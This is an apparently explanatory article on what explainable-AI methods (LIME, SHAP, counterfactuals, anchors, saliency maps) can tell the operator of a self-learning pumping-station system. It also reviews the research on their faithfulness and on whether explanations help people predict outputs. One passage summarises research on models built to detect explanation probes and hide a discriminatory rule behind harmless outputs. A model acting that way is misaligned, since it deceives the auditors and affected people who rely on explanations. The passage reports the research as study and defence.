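# What explainable AI can and cannot give the operator of a self-learning system

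## What does the operator of a self-learning system need to know?

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that tries to explain why a machine-learning system produced a particular output. It is needed because training, rather than rules written by engineers, determines how such a system behaves. Training adjusts a large number of internal parameters until the outputs fit a set of examples, and in a big neural network nobody can simply read the reason for an output from those parameters. This was less of a problem for older AI. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, used hand-written rules and could print the chain of rules behind a diagnosis. According to the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on how people work alongside AI, such traces improved trust and insight but rested on a narrow idea of what people want from an explanation.

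What people want to know about a system depends a good deal on their role. An operator uses or supervises the system while it runs and can accept its output, override it or stop it. Operators rarely build the system and may never meet the people who did.

### The pumping station

In an imaginary pumping station, four electric pumps lift drinking water into a town's reservoir. Sensors on each pump record temperature, vibration and motor load, and a machine-learning system uses these readings to advise the operator when to shut a pump down. At two in the morning, the system advises her to stop pump 2, and she must decide whether to do so. If she stops it and nothing was wrong, the reservoir will run low by breakfast and a mechanic will have been called out at night unnecessarily. If she keeps it running and a bearing is failing, the motor may be ruined within the hour.

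Real plants come fairly close to this. *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*, an article in the trade magazine Wastewater Digest, reports that water and wastewater facilities across the United States now use machine learning to inform operators' decisions rather than to automate the work. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a closer counterpart, VIPER, which Idaho National Laboratory developed with the utility PSEG for circulating-water pumps at two nuclear plant sites. The software's models use data including motor temperatures and vibration, and its screen shows a diagnosis, a confidence level and a chart of the measurements that most influenced the result. But VIPER advises on maintenance, not immediate shutdown,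 so its users will usually have more time to think than the operator at the pumping station.

She has four questions about the advice on her screen.

- Why this advice?
- What will it advise next?
- When is it wrong?
- Has it changed?

Of the operator's questions, only "why this advice?" has to be answered with reasons. To know what the system will advise next, say when demand rises at six and the load on pump 3 climbs, she needs a forecast. To know when it is wrong, she needs a description of the conditions under which it errs. One such condition may be a planned change that looks like a fault. Walker and colleagues connected VIPER's trend display to the plant's operation logs because a large jump in the data may only mean that somebody switched a pump off. Whether the system has changed since she learned to work with it is a factual question, which she might be able to answer in part from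 a good maintenance log.

Reasons may help the operator with her other needs, and much of the case for explainable AI rests on the hope that they do. But they help only indirectly, because she has to use an explanation of tonight's advice to predict tomorrow's. IEEE P7001, a transparency standard for autonomous systems, treats the two needs as separate. According to *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), end users under that standard might want plain-language answers to "why did you do that?" and also to "what would you do if ...?" Both kinds of answer inform a decision. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a proposal for making the evidence behind AI output visible, describes the operator's main question as whether to rely on a claim, challenge it or escalate it.

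The operator's needs also depend on how much time she has. During an incident she may have no time to study a chart, though she may have time a few days later. The National Academies committee distinguishes a display, which shows what a system is doing in real time, from an explanation, which looks back at the reasoning behind an action. The committee thinks that people doing fast-moving work will decide mainly from the display, and that explanations will mostly help later, by improving the operator's understanding before the next incident.

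### What other people want from an explanation

The vendor's developer, the water regulator's auditor and a household that lost its water could all ask for an explanation of the same shutdown, but they need different ones. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) groups such people by what they know and what they want. Developers know the technology well but the domain poorly, and they want to debug and improve the model. Operators know their domain, such as pumps, patients or loans, but little about machine learning, and they want support for a decision. Auditors know both moderately well and check for fairness, robustness and compliance with the rules. People affected by a decision typically know little about either and want to understand or contest it.

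These aims can conflict. An auditor may demand formal, rigorous documentation, which *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes can conflict with the simplicity that end users seek. A full record of every computation would help an inquiry into a burnt-out motor but would be useless to the operator on the night the motor failed. In *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), Tomsett, Braines and colleagues describe a sharper conflict in lending, where an applicant wants to know how to get a better risk score and the lender worries that applicants who understand the system too well will game it.

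Tomsett and colleagues also distinguish the "operator", who gives a system its inputs and receives its outputs, from the "executor", who makes the decision. In their military example, analysts run the system and a mission commander gives the order. The woman at the pumping station does both jobs, so she needs to understand the output and judge whether it is good enough to act on.

Dhar and colleagues recommend explanations of single outputs for operators, and explanations of a model's overall behaviour for developers and auditors. Explanations of single outputs seem right for an operator who wants to know why the system gave a particular piece of advice. They help much less if she wants to know when the system errs, because that question is about its general behaviour, and here her needs are closer to an auditor's than the scheme allows. People also move between roles; an operator who writes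 up an incident, for example, is doing some auditing. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* cites interviews by Hoffman and colleagues in which people took up the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles that were not their own.

### How a system can change under its operator

"Self-learning" covers any system whose behaviour comes from training and may change later. What the operator can know about such a system depends heavily on how it changes.

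At one extreme, the vendor trains a model once and freezes it. Its parameters then stay the same, but its surroundings change. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) gives the example of a hospital that replaces its record-keeping software. The same information then reaches a diagnostic model in a different format, and the model performs worse. At the pumping station, a new make of vibration sensor could likewise make the model's advice worse, even though nobody has changed the model.

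More often the vendor retrains the model at intervals. Hatherley distinguishes two versions of this practice. In conventional updating, monitoring is minimal, and engineers collect data and issue an update after users flag a problem or an occasional audit finds one. In dynamic updating, engineers monitor performance continuously but still release each update as a separate event. In both cases, at least in principle, each update separates an old version of the model from a new one. The operator may not hear about the update, because developers can often update systems remotely with little notice to users, as the National Academies committee points out. Her own corrections don't take effect at once either. The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from a European research project on industrial AI that ended in 2025, warns that retraining a complex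 model on users' feedback can take hours or days.

In continuous updating, the model routinely learns from new data, both to improve it and to keep it steady. There may then be no obvious moment for the operator to reassess the system. Copies of the same model can also start to behave differently. If two stations run the same product and each copy learns from its own pumps, an operator who covers a shift at the other station may get different advice from identical readings.

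Some systems adapt without any change to their parameters. They store records of earlier incidents or the operator's comments, and add some of this material to the input when they produce the next output. If the operator dismisses three alarms about pump 2 as sensor faults and the system keeps a note of each, the fourth alarm may come later, or not at all, on readings that would have triggered it a month earlier. The version number on the screen will not have changed. This is easy to do with language models, because the system can put stored text in front of the question. To tell whether such a system has changed, the operator needs to know what it has stored as well as which model is running.

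Hatherley describes a doctor who enters the same inputs for two patients who are alike in every relevant respect, one before an update and one after, and receives two different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis is not necessarily better. An operator working with pump readings instead of symptoms has the same problem. What Hatherley calls update opacity, the user's inability to see how or why an update changed the system, makes it worse.

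### Six terms

Six terms recur in research on operators and explanations, and writers do not always keep them apart.

| Term | Meaning | At the pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | An attitude towards the system | She feels easier on nights when it is running |
| Reliance | Acting on the system's output | She stops pump 2 because the screen advises it |
| Appropriate reliance | Accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong | She stops the pump for a failing bearing and keeps it running when the cause is a loose sensor |
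| Mental model | The operator's own working picture of how the system behaves and where it errs | "It overreacts to vibration just after a pump starts" |
| Faithfulness | How accurately an explanation describes what the model computed | The chart puts vibration first, and vibration did in fact do most to produce the advice |
| Simulatability | How well a person can predict the model's outputs on inputs not yet seen | Given a fresh set of readings, she can tell whether the system will advise a stop |

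Trust and reliance can easily differ. The operator may doubt the system's advice to stop the pump but follow it because company rules require it, or trust the advice but keep pumping because there is a fire in the town. Trust can also grow for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the advice. The National Academies committee draws on a model by Lee and See in which trust may rest on feeling, on a familiar manner or on a grasp of the underlying reasoning. An explanation in the vocabulary of pump mechanics could therefore gain her trust because it sounds like a colleague, whatever its content. So we learn rather little from a survey in which operators report more trust after seeing explanations. Appropriate reliance is a harder test because it counts both following bad advice and rejecting good advice as errors.

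Operators build their mental model of a system mostly from experience. Hatherley describes users learning when to rely on a system by using it repeatedly. A change to the system can leave them worse off for a time because their mental model is still of the old version.

An explanation can be unfaithful even when the advice it accompanies is sound. The EXPLAIN Project found that designers treat the model and the tool that explains it as separate things, but operators often don't. If the chart on an operator's screen shows temperature as the main driver when it was really vibration, the operator has no obvious way to tell whether the diagnosis is wrong or only the chart.

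### Describing a computation and predicting the next one

An explanation can describe a computation correctly and still leave the operator unable to predict the next output. In a hypothetical example, a system computes a risk score between 0 and 1 and advises a shutdown whenever the score passes 0.70. Pump 2 scores 0.82. The screen shows exactly how the system computed this score, with a starting value of 0.30, plus 0.38 for vibration, 0.10 for temperature and 0.04 for load.

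Suppose that tomorrow night the vibration and temperature are the same but the load has fallen by half. The operator can't tell from the four numbers whether the system will advise a stop. The model may have learned that strong vibration is normal at full load and alarming at half load, in which case the score goes up, or it may equally have learned the opposite. The small figure for load doesn't help her, because it describes load's contribution at tonight's readings, not how vibration's contribution changes with load. To predict tomorrow's advice, she needs to know how the score changes when the readings differ from tonight's, and a correct explanation of tonight's score may not include that.

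A track record, by contrast, lets the operator predict what the system will do without understanding why. Suppose the station's log shows that mechanics found a real fault after 180 of the last 200 shutdown recommendations. She can then expect roughly nine in ten future recommendations to be right. If she has also noticed that the system nearly always flags pump 3 within an hour of the reservoir starting to refill, she can predict the next output itself. These predictions are reliable only to the extent that the future resembles the past, so a new sensor or an update can make them wrong without warning.

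The same account can sometimes both explain a system's outputs and predict them. If the system followed a single rule, such as "advise a stop when vibration passes a fixed limit", stating that rule would explain and predict every output. Explaining and predicting become separate tasks when the model is too complicated for any short account to be complete, which is usually why people want an explanation.

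### What the field promised its users

The field has promised users both things, most clearly in a four-year programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) defines explainable AI as systems that can give a user the reasons for their outputs, make clear what they do well and badly, and help the user anticipate their future behaviour. One of its examples is an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route and has to understand how it makes decisions to use it properly on later missions. The programme's slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), list six questions from a user, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?", and promise that the user will know the answers. None of the six is about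 whether the system has changed, which is a little odd, since Gunning and Aha mention that the algorithms intelligence analysts work with are subject to drift. Gunning, who managed the programme, told Communications of the ACM that a main goal was appropriate trust, meaning that people "know the cases when they can trust it and when they shouldn't trust it". The evaluation plan's possible measures included users' ratings of how clear and useful an explanation was, and whether users could predict what the system would do.

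## How is an explanation produced, and how well does it describe the model?

Most explanations an operator sees are post-hoc, meaning that a second program produces them after the model has given its output, without changing the model. Engineers could instead choose a model simple enough to read directly, but complex models are often more accurate, and a post-hoc method can work on a model that already exists.

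Many explanation programs do little more than run the model repeatedly with different inputs, record how the output changes, and summarize the results briefly enough to fit on a screen. They differ in which changes they try and which results they keep.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Their idea was that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply close to one particular input. For the advice to stop pump 2, LIME would work like this:

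1. It makes several thousand variations on tonight's readings, with the temperature a little higher in one, the vibration a little lower in another, and so on.
2. It runs the model on each variation and records the score.
3. It gives each variation a weight, exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance from tonight's readings and σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. Close variations count for a lot and distant ones for almost nothing.
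4. It fits a linear model to the weighted scores, usually keeping only a handful of inputs.

If f is the original model, g the linear one and π(z) the weight of variation z, the fit makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

The coefficients of g are the explanation. LIME varies a text by leaving out words and an image by greying out patches. On a laptop of the time, an explanation for a model made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds with 5,000 variations, and one for a large image network took about ten minutes.

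LIME can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer who sees this knows that the classifier will probably fail on other text.

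LIME depends on the model being roughly linear near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that where it isn't, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and they suggest measuring how well the linear approximation fits and telling the user. The width of the neighbourhood also matters. Suppose vibration adds nothing to a model's score below 7 mm/s and adds 0.4 above that, and tonight's reading is 6 mm/s. LIME gives vibration a coefficient near zero if the neighbourhood is narrow and a clearly positive one if it is wide. Each coefficient is accurate for its neighbourhood, but a bar chart of coefficients doesn't show which neighbourhood was used.

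Because the variations are random, two runs on the same readings can also give somewhat different charts. Researchers are still working on this problem, and *Improving LIME Stability via Density-Awareness* proposes one modified version of the method.

### Shapley values

Another family of methods starts from the output and divides it up among the inputs. The rule for dividing comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how to share a payoff fairly among players who had earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their method SHAP on this rule. The inputs are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. Input i receives

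$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here F is the set of all inputs, S is any group of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. The last bracket is the change in output when i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. The formula thus gives the average change in output from adding i, taken over every order in which the inputs can be added one at a time.

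A shutdown model might use two readings, temperature and vibration, each either normal or high. Its score is 0.2 when both are normal, 0.5 when only temperature is high, 0.3 when only vibration is high, and 0.9 when both are high. Tonight both are high, so there is a rise of 0.7 to divide between the two readings.

If temperature comes first, it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5, a gain of 0.3. If it comes second, it raises the score from 0.3 to 0.9, a gain of 0.6. Its average gain is 0.45. Vibration adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, an average of 0.25. The two averages sum to 0.70, the full rise in the score from 0.2 to 0.9.

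High temperature alone adds 0.3 to the model's output and high vibration alone adds 0.1, but together they add 0.7. The Shapley rule splits the extra 0.3 equally between the two readings, which gives 0.45 for temperature and 0.25 for vibration. These figures don't show that the extra 0.3 appears only when both readings are high.

This matters to an operator who wants to know what the system will do next. Suppose a neighbouring station has a different model, and both systems advise a stop when the score passes 0.70.

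| | Operator's station | Neighbouring station |
|---|---|---|
| Score, both readings normal | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Score, high temperature only | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Score, high vibration only | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Score, both high | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value of temperature | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shapley value of vibration | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two charts would look identical, so the operator can't tell from the chart which kind of system she has. If the vibration then settles while the temperature stays high, only the first system will withdraw its advice.

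SHAP interaction values, an extension of SHAP, keep the joint effect separate. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* uses them to interpret its own models. For the operator's pump, these values would be 0.3 for temperature, 0.1 for vibration and 0.3 for the combination, which fully describes this small example. However, a model with 20 readings has 190 pairs, and effects that need three readings at once would still be spread over the pairs.

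Lundberg and Lee justify SHAP with a uniqueness theorem. Among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have three properties. The contributions add up to the output, an absent input receives zero, and an input's assigned value does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's usual settings can violate the first or the third. The theorem determines how to divide a score among the inputs, but such a division may still be the wrong thing to give an operator.

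SHAP also requires a decision about what "not known" means, since most models can't run with a reading missing. In practice the program fills the gap with values from a set of background data and averages the results. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* points out that SHAP values depend on which background the analyst chooses, and that importance can shift between correlated inputs. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent inputs, an input's SHAP value is its coefficient times its difference from the background average. Suppose each degree adds 0.01 to the score and the motor is at 80 °C. For the same model and reading, the SHAP value for temperature is 0.20 against a yearly average of 60 °C but only 0.05 against a summer average of 75 °C.

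Computing Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation, because 20 inputs form more than a million groups. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's approximations, samples some of the groups and fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the model's coefficients approximate the Shapley values. TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly for models built from decision trees.

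### Counterfactuals and rules

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations to help people understand an automated decision that affects them, contest it or get a different one next time. A program typically produces the explanation by searching for an input that gives a different output but differs as little as possible from the real input.

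At the operator's station, the search would find that the system would not have advised a stop if the vibration had been normal. At the neighbouring station that statement would be false, because high temperature alone is enough there. So a counterfactual can distinguish two systems that have the same Shapley values. Anyone can check a counterfactual by running the model once on the altered readings.

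A counterfactual explanation covers only one change that would have altered the output, and there are usually many. At the operator's station, a normal temperature would also have prevented the advice. Which change counts as "closest" depends on how the program weighs a degree of temperature against a millimetre per second of vibration, and a person has to set that weighting.

Rule explanations cover more cases. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a method that looks for an if-then rule, called an anchor, under which the model almost always gives the same output, whatever the other inputs are. For the operator's pump, the anchor would be "if temperature and vibration are both high, the system advises a stop", and for the neighbouring pump it would be "if temperature is high, the system advises a stop".

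The program builds the rule one condition at a time. Starting with an empty rule, it tries adding each feature of the present case and estimates by sampling the longer rule's precision, which is how often the model's output stays the same when the rule holds. It keeps the best candidate and repeats until the samples show with statistical confidence that precision has reached a set level, which was 0.95 in the paper. A good anchor has both high precision and high coverage, which is the proportion of cases to which the rule applies.

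Ribeiro and colleagues developed anchors partly as a criticism of their earlier method, LIME. A linear explanation doesn't show where it stops being valid. In one of their examples, LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", and a reader could easily assume the same weight applies in a sentence where "not" makes the review negative. An anchor applies only when all its conditions hold, so the reader can tell which cases it doesn't cover.

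The 0.95 applies to the program's samples, so the rule may fail more often if next week's readings combine in ways that those samples rarely contained. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, notes that the method has to cut continuous readings into bands, which can create arbitrary thresholds, and that it may find no suitable rule if the required precision is too strict or the model too complex. The operator probably most wants help with cases close to the boundary between two outputs, but Ribeiro and colleagues expect the rules for those cases to be longer.

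### Explanations that hardly depend on the model

An explanation can look convincing and yet have little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests for this problem in saliency maps, which are pictures that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the output. Many methods for drawing these maps start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a pixel changes very slightly.

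In the first test, the researchers took a trained network and replaced its learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, until none were left. A map that describes what the network learned should change a great deal. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. They then compared its maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

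Plain gradients and GradCAM, which works from the network's last image-processing layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the output back to the pixels, failed, and so did its combination with GradCAM. In the first test, the maps from these two methods barely changed however much of the network the researchers destroyed. The researchers also ran an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a trained model, and its pictures looked strikingly like the maps from some of the explanation methods.

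Integrated gradients is a widely used method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The outline of a bird was still recognisable in its explanations after the researchers had randomised many layers. But the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the output, were scrambled almost at once, and someone judging by eye would have missed this.

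These results are from 2018, and later work has questioned the tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a revised version that uses images with several objects or parts of objects, for which a trained network and a random one should produce different maps. Guided backpropagation passes that version, so whether a method passes depends partly on the images used. Passing shows only that a map responds to the model, and the map may still describe the model badly.

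### Explanations that disagree, and models that deceive

If several methods explained an output in the same way, that might reasonably reassure an operator or her vendor. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) examined how often methods agree in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 said they almost always used more than one method on the same output and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists said methods disagreed when they picked different top inputs, ranked them in a different order or gave them opposite signs. They mostly ignored differences in the numbers, because the methods use different scales.

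The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, to models trained on four datasets. On a neural network that rated criminal defendants from seven facts about them, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. Agreement varied more on images. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on which patches mattered, while integrated gradients and another gradient method had a correlation of almost zero when compared pixel by pixel.

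Disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than that for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, and seemed to grow with the number of inputs. The models were small by 2026 standards, so there is little reason to expect better agreement on larger ones.

Two methods can disagree and both be correct, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while a Shapley value measures a share of the distance from an average. But people rarely choose between methods on those grounds. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with such methods and asked how they resolved conflicts in their own work. Of the answers, 86% described either an arbitrary habit, such as going with a favourite method, or having no way to decide. When an operator sees only one chart, whoever configured the software has in effect made the choice for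 her.

One response is to train the model so that explanation methods disagree less. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for the developer to adjust the amount of disagreement during training. The operator would then see fewer conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both mislead, so agreement produced this way is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model.

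*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a vendor can also deliberately deceive both methods. Both run the model on artificial inputs, which often look different from real ones. A vendor can build a model that detects the difference, follows a discriminatory rule on real cases and gives harmless outputs on the artificial ones. The explanation then describes the harmless behaviour. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2025, when *SHLIME* proposed a defence.

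Models that weren't designed to mislead can have a milder form of the same problem. Motor load and temperature normally rise together, but an explanation program that varies them separately will run the model on a cold motor at full load. The training data may not include anything similar, so the model's output for that case is close to arbitrary. The explanation of tonight's advice is then partly based on that output.

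### What an attribution cannot guarantee

The operator cannot, in general, infer from a vibration value of 0.25 that more vibration would raise the score and less would lower it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves this.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the values it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline data. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the value it would receive on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

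The theorem also needs two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary around its present value and that some of the baseline data lie outside the range the user is asking about. If the operator asks what happens between 5 and 7 mm/s, one baseline reading of 2 mm/s may be enough. The second assumption is that the type of model can behave one way near the present input and vary freely elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can.

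Under these assumptions, a user who has only the attribution can't be sure of doing better than a coin toss at distinguishing two possible behaviours of the model near the current input. The proof relies on constructed cases, such as one model whose score rises with vibration near tonight's reading and another whose score falls. Changing how each model behaves far from tonight's readings can give vibration any Shapley value in either model, so both can have the same value. SHAP mixes the behaviour near the input with the behaviour far away, and the user can't separate the two. A positive value therefore doesn't guarantee that raising the input would raise the output, and a value of zero doesn't guarantee that the input has no effect.

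This is a worst-case result, and real training might rarely produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary ones. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and varied single inputs by up to a tenth of their range. They then checked whether the attributions showed which way the output changed, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was about as good as chance. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, whose behaviour all the methods recover exactly, or to simple gradients used for extremely small changes.

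Later theorems address other aspects of the problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution to single inputs fails even for very simple functions if one group of inputs is correlated, and proposes giving a value to the group as a whole. At the pumping station, this would mean one figure for "temperature and vibration together". *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with proofs checked in the mathematical software Lean, concludes that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This is because several equally accurate models can differ in how they use inputs that carry much the same information. A ranking faithful to one of these models will then be wrong for another, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the ranking to learn about the pump.

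Bilodeau and colleagues suggest instead running the model on the cases one cares about. They calculate that, for ten inputs and a model whose output can't change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs would show whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%. The test would raise no false alarms and would miss fewer than one sensitive model in ten. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so the method is impractical for describing a whole model, but an operator rarely needs that. If she could enter a lower load for six o'clock and see the score, she would have an exact answer for those readings, as long as the model stayed the same. She would still have to enter readings that could occur together.

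### The case for the defence

A defender of Shapley values can accept all of this. Lundberg and Lee define an input's SHAP value as its share of the difference between the model's average output and its output in this case, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. For the pump, 0.45 and 0.25 are correct by that definition. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that they are poor answers to a different question, which is what would happen if a reading changed. On this view, the fault lies with whoever uses SHAP values to answer that second question.

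The reply is mathematically sound, but it is less reassuring in practice because experts also confuse the two questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often design a procedure before specifying the narrow question it should answer, then treat whatever it computes as the definition of importance, so nobody can say what a wrong answer would be.

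Haufe and colleagues also show how a correct description of the model can mislead somebody about the world. Suppose the vibration sensor on pump 2 also picks up shaking from pump 3, and a second sensor on the floor measures only that shaking. A good model will subtract the floor reading from the pump reading to isolate the bearing. The floor sensor then gets a substantial value in the chart, although its reading has no connection with the state of the bearing. An experienced operator might conclude that the system is wrong to use the floor sensor and reject good advice. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. According to Haufe and colleagues, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations can all give weight to suppressors, and so can models simple enough to read directly.

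Counterfactuals can also mislead the operator, even when they are true. It may be true that the system would not have advised a stop if the temperature had been lower. But if the operator responds by pointing a fan at the temperature sensor, the advice will go away, but the bearing will still fail.

Some critics would abandon post-hoc explanation for users altogether. In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that a simplified account of a model must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, since a fully faithful one would make the model itself understandable and the explanation unnecessary. This is persuasive for summaries of a whole complex model but too sweeping for smaller claims, because a single run of the model can confirm a counterfactual, and sampling can estimate a rule's precision. Afroogh and colleagues accept that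 the tools are useful for debugging, as LIME was with the message headers. But a developer has time to test whether a suspicious input in a chart matters, while the operator has to decide about pump 2 within the hour.

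## Does an explanation help people predict what the system will do?

An explanation of one score can mislead an operator who uses it to predict another. Suppose a model gives a motor a score of 0.2 when temperature and vibration are normal and 0.9 when both are high. The operator's chart attributes 0.45 of the increase to temperature and 0.25 to vibration. If vibration then returns to normal but the motor stays hot, the model's score is 0.5. The obvious way to forecast it, adding the 0.45 for temperature to the normal score of 0.2, gives 0.65.

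Her estimate is off by 0.15 because the figure for temperature includes half of the joint effect, which disappears when the vibration is normal. At the neighbouring station the same sum also gives 0.65, but the real score is 0.8. The values have to add up only for tonight's readings, and she will probably see a mixture of high and normal readings next.

Both systems advise a stop when the score is above 0.70. When the operator estimates 0.65, she expects no stop, which is correct at her own station but wrong at the other. Her error does no harm until her estimate and the true score fall on different sides of 0.70, so she might use the chart this way for weeks before finding out it doesn't work.

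A reading that gets zero on the chart can cause a worse surprise. Suppose the model ignores motor load when it is above half the maximum, but below that adds 0.4 to the score if the motor is hot, because a lightly loaded motor shouldn't be hot. If the load is 80% tonight, LIME with a narrow neighbourhood gives it a weight of about zero, which is correct at that load. But an operator who concludes that load doesn't matter won't expect the score for a hot motor to jump from 0.5 to 0.9 when the load drops to 40% before dawn.

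An inaccurate description of a system can also help people predict what it will do. The rule "it advises a stop when vibration stays above 7 mm/s for ten minutes" might match a neural network's advice on 95 nights out of 100, even though the network computes nothing of the kind. The operator could still use the rule to predict the advice quite well. Checking whether an explanation is faithful to the model therefore can't replace a test in which people make predictions.

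### Testing people's predictions

Two tests of this kind are common. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output on a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see one case with its output and predict the output on an altered version of it. The operator does something like counterfactual simulation when she predicts what the system will advise at six with tonight's explanation still on the screen. Predicting its advice during an incident next month will be closer to forward simulation, because she will have to rely on what she remembers.

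Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed the forward and counterfactual tests in 2017. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both with four precautions that no earlier study had combined. The first was to prevent explanations from revealing the output people had to predict. A LIME explanation, for instance, comes with the model's predicted probability. In the forward test, people therefore studied explanations of some cases and predicted the output for others. In the counterfactual test, they saw an explanation of the original case and predicted the output for the altered one.

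The researchers also measured accuracy before people saw any explanations, since people learn something about a model just from watching it. They balanced the cases so that the model was right on half of them. Otherwise a participant could score well by working out the true answer and assuming that the model had given it. Everybody had to answer every item. Ribeiro and colleagues had let people skip items in their own test of anchors, which favours explanations that apply to only a few cases.

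The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics and had passed a test on how the explanations worked. They made 2,166 predictions about two kinds of neural network. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal facts to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

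Each participant worked with one of five kinds of explanation. The first two were LIME and anchors. The third, "prototype", showed the known example that the model treated as most similar to the present case. The fourth, "decision boundary", listed, step by step, a few edits to the case that would reverse the model's output. The fifth combined the other four.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, put them away and predicted the model's outputs for up to 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with a 95% margin of error. The first two results columns split the predictions by data type, and the last two split them by test type.

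| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

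Before seeing explanations, people predicted about 63% of the outputs correctly for film reviews and 71% for income records, where guessing would give 50%. Only two changes are clearly different from zero: LIME on income records, where the true gain is probably between 2 and 20 points, and prototypes in the counterfactual test, where it is probably between 1 and 18. Even these could be due to chance, because among 20 estimates, one would on average pass the usual 5% test of significance if no explanation had any effect.

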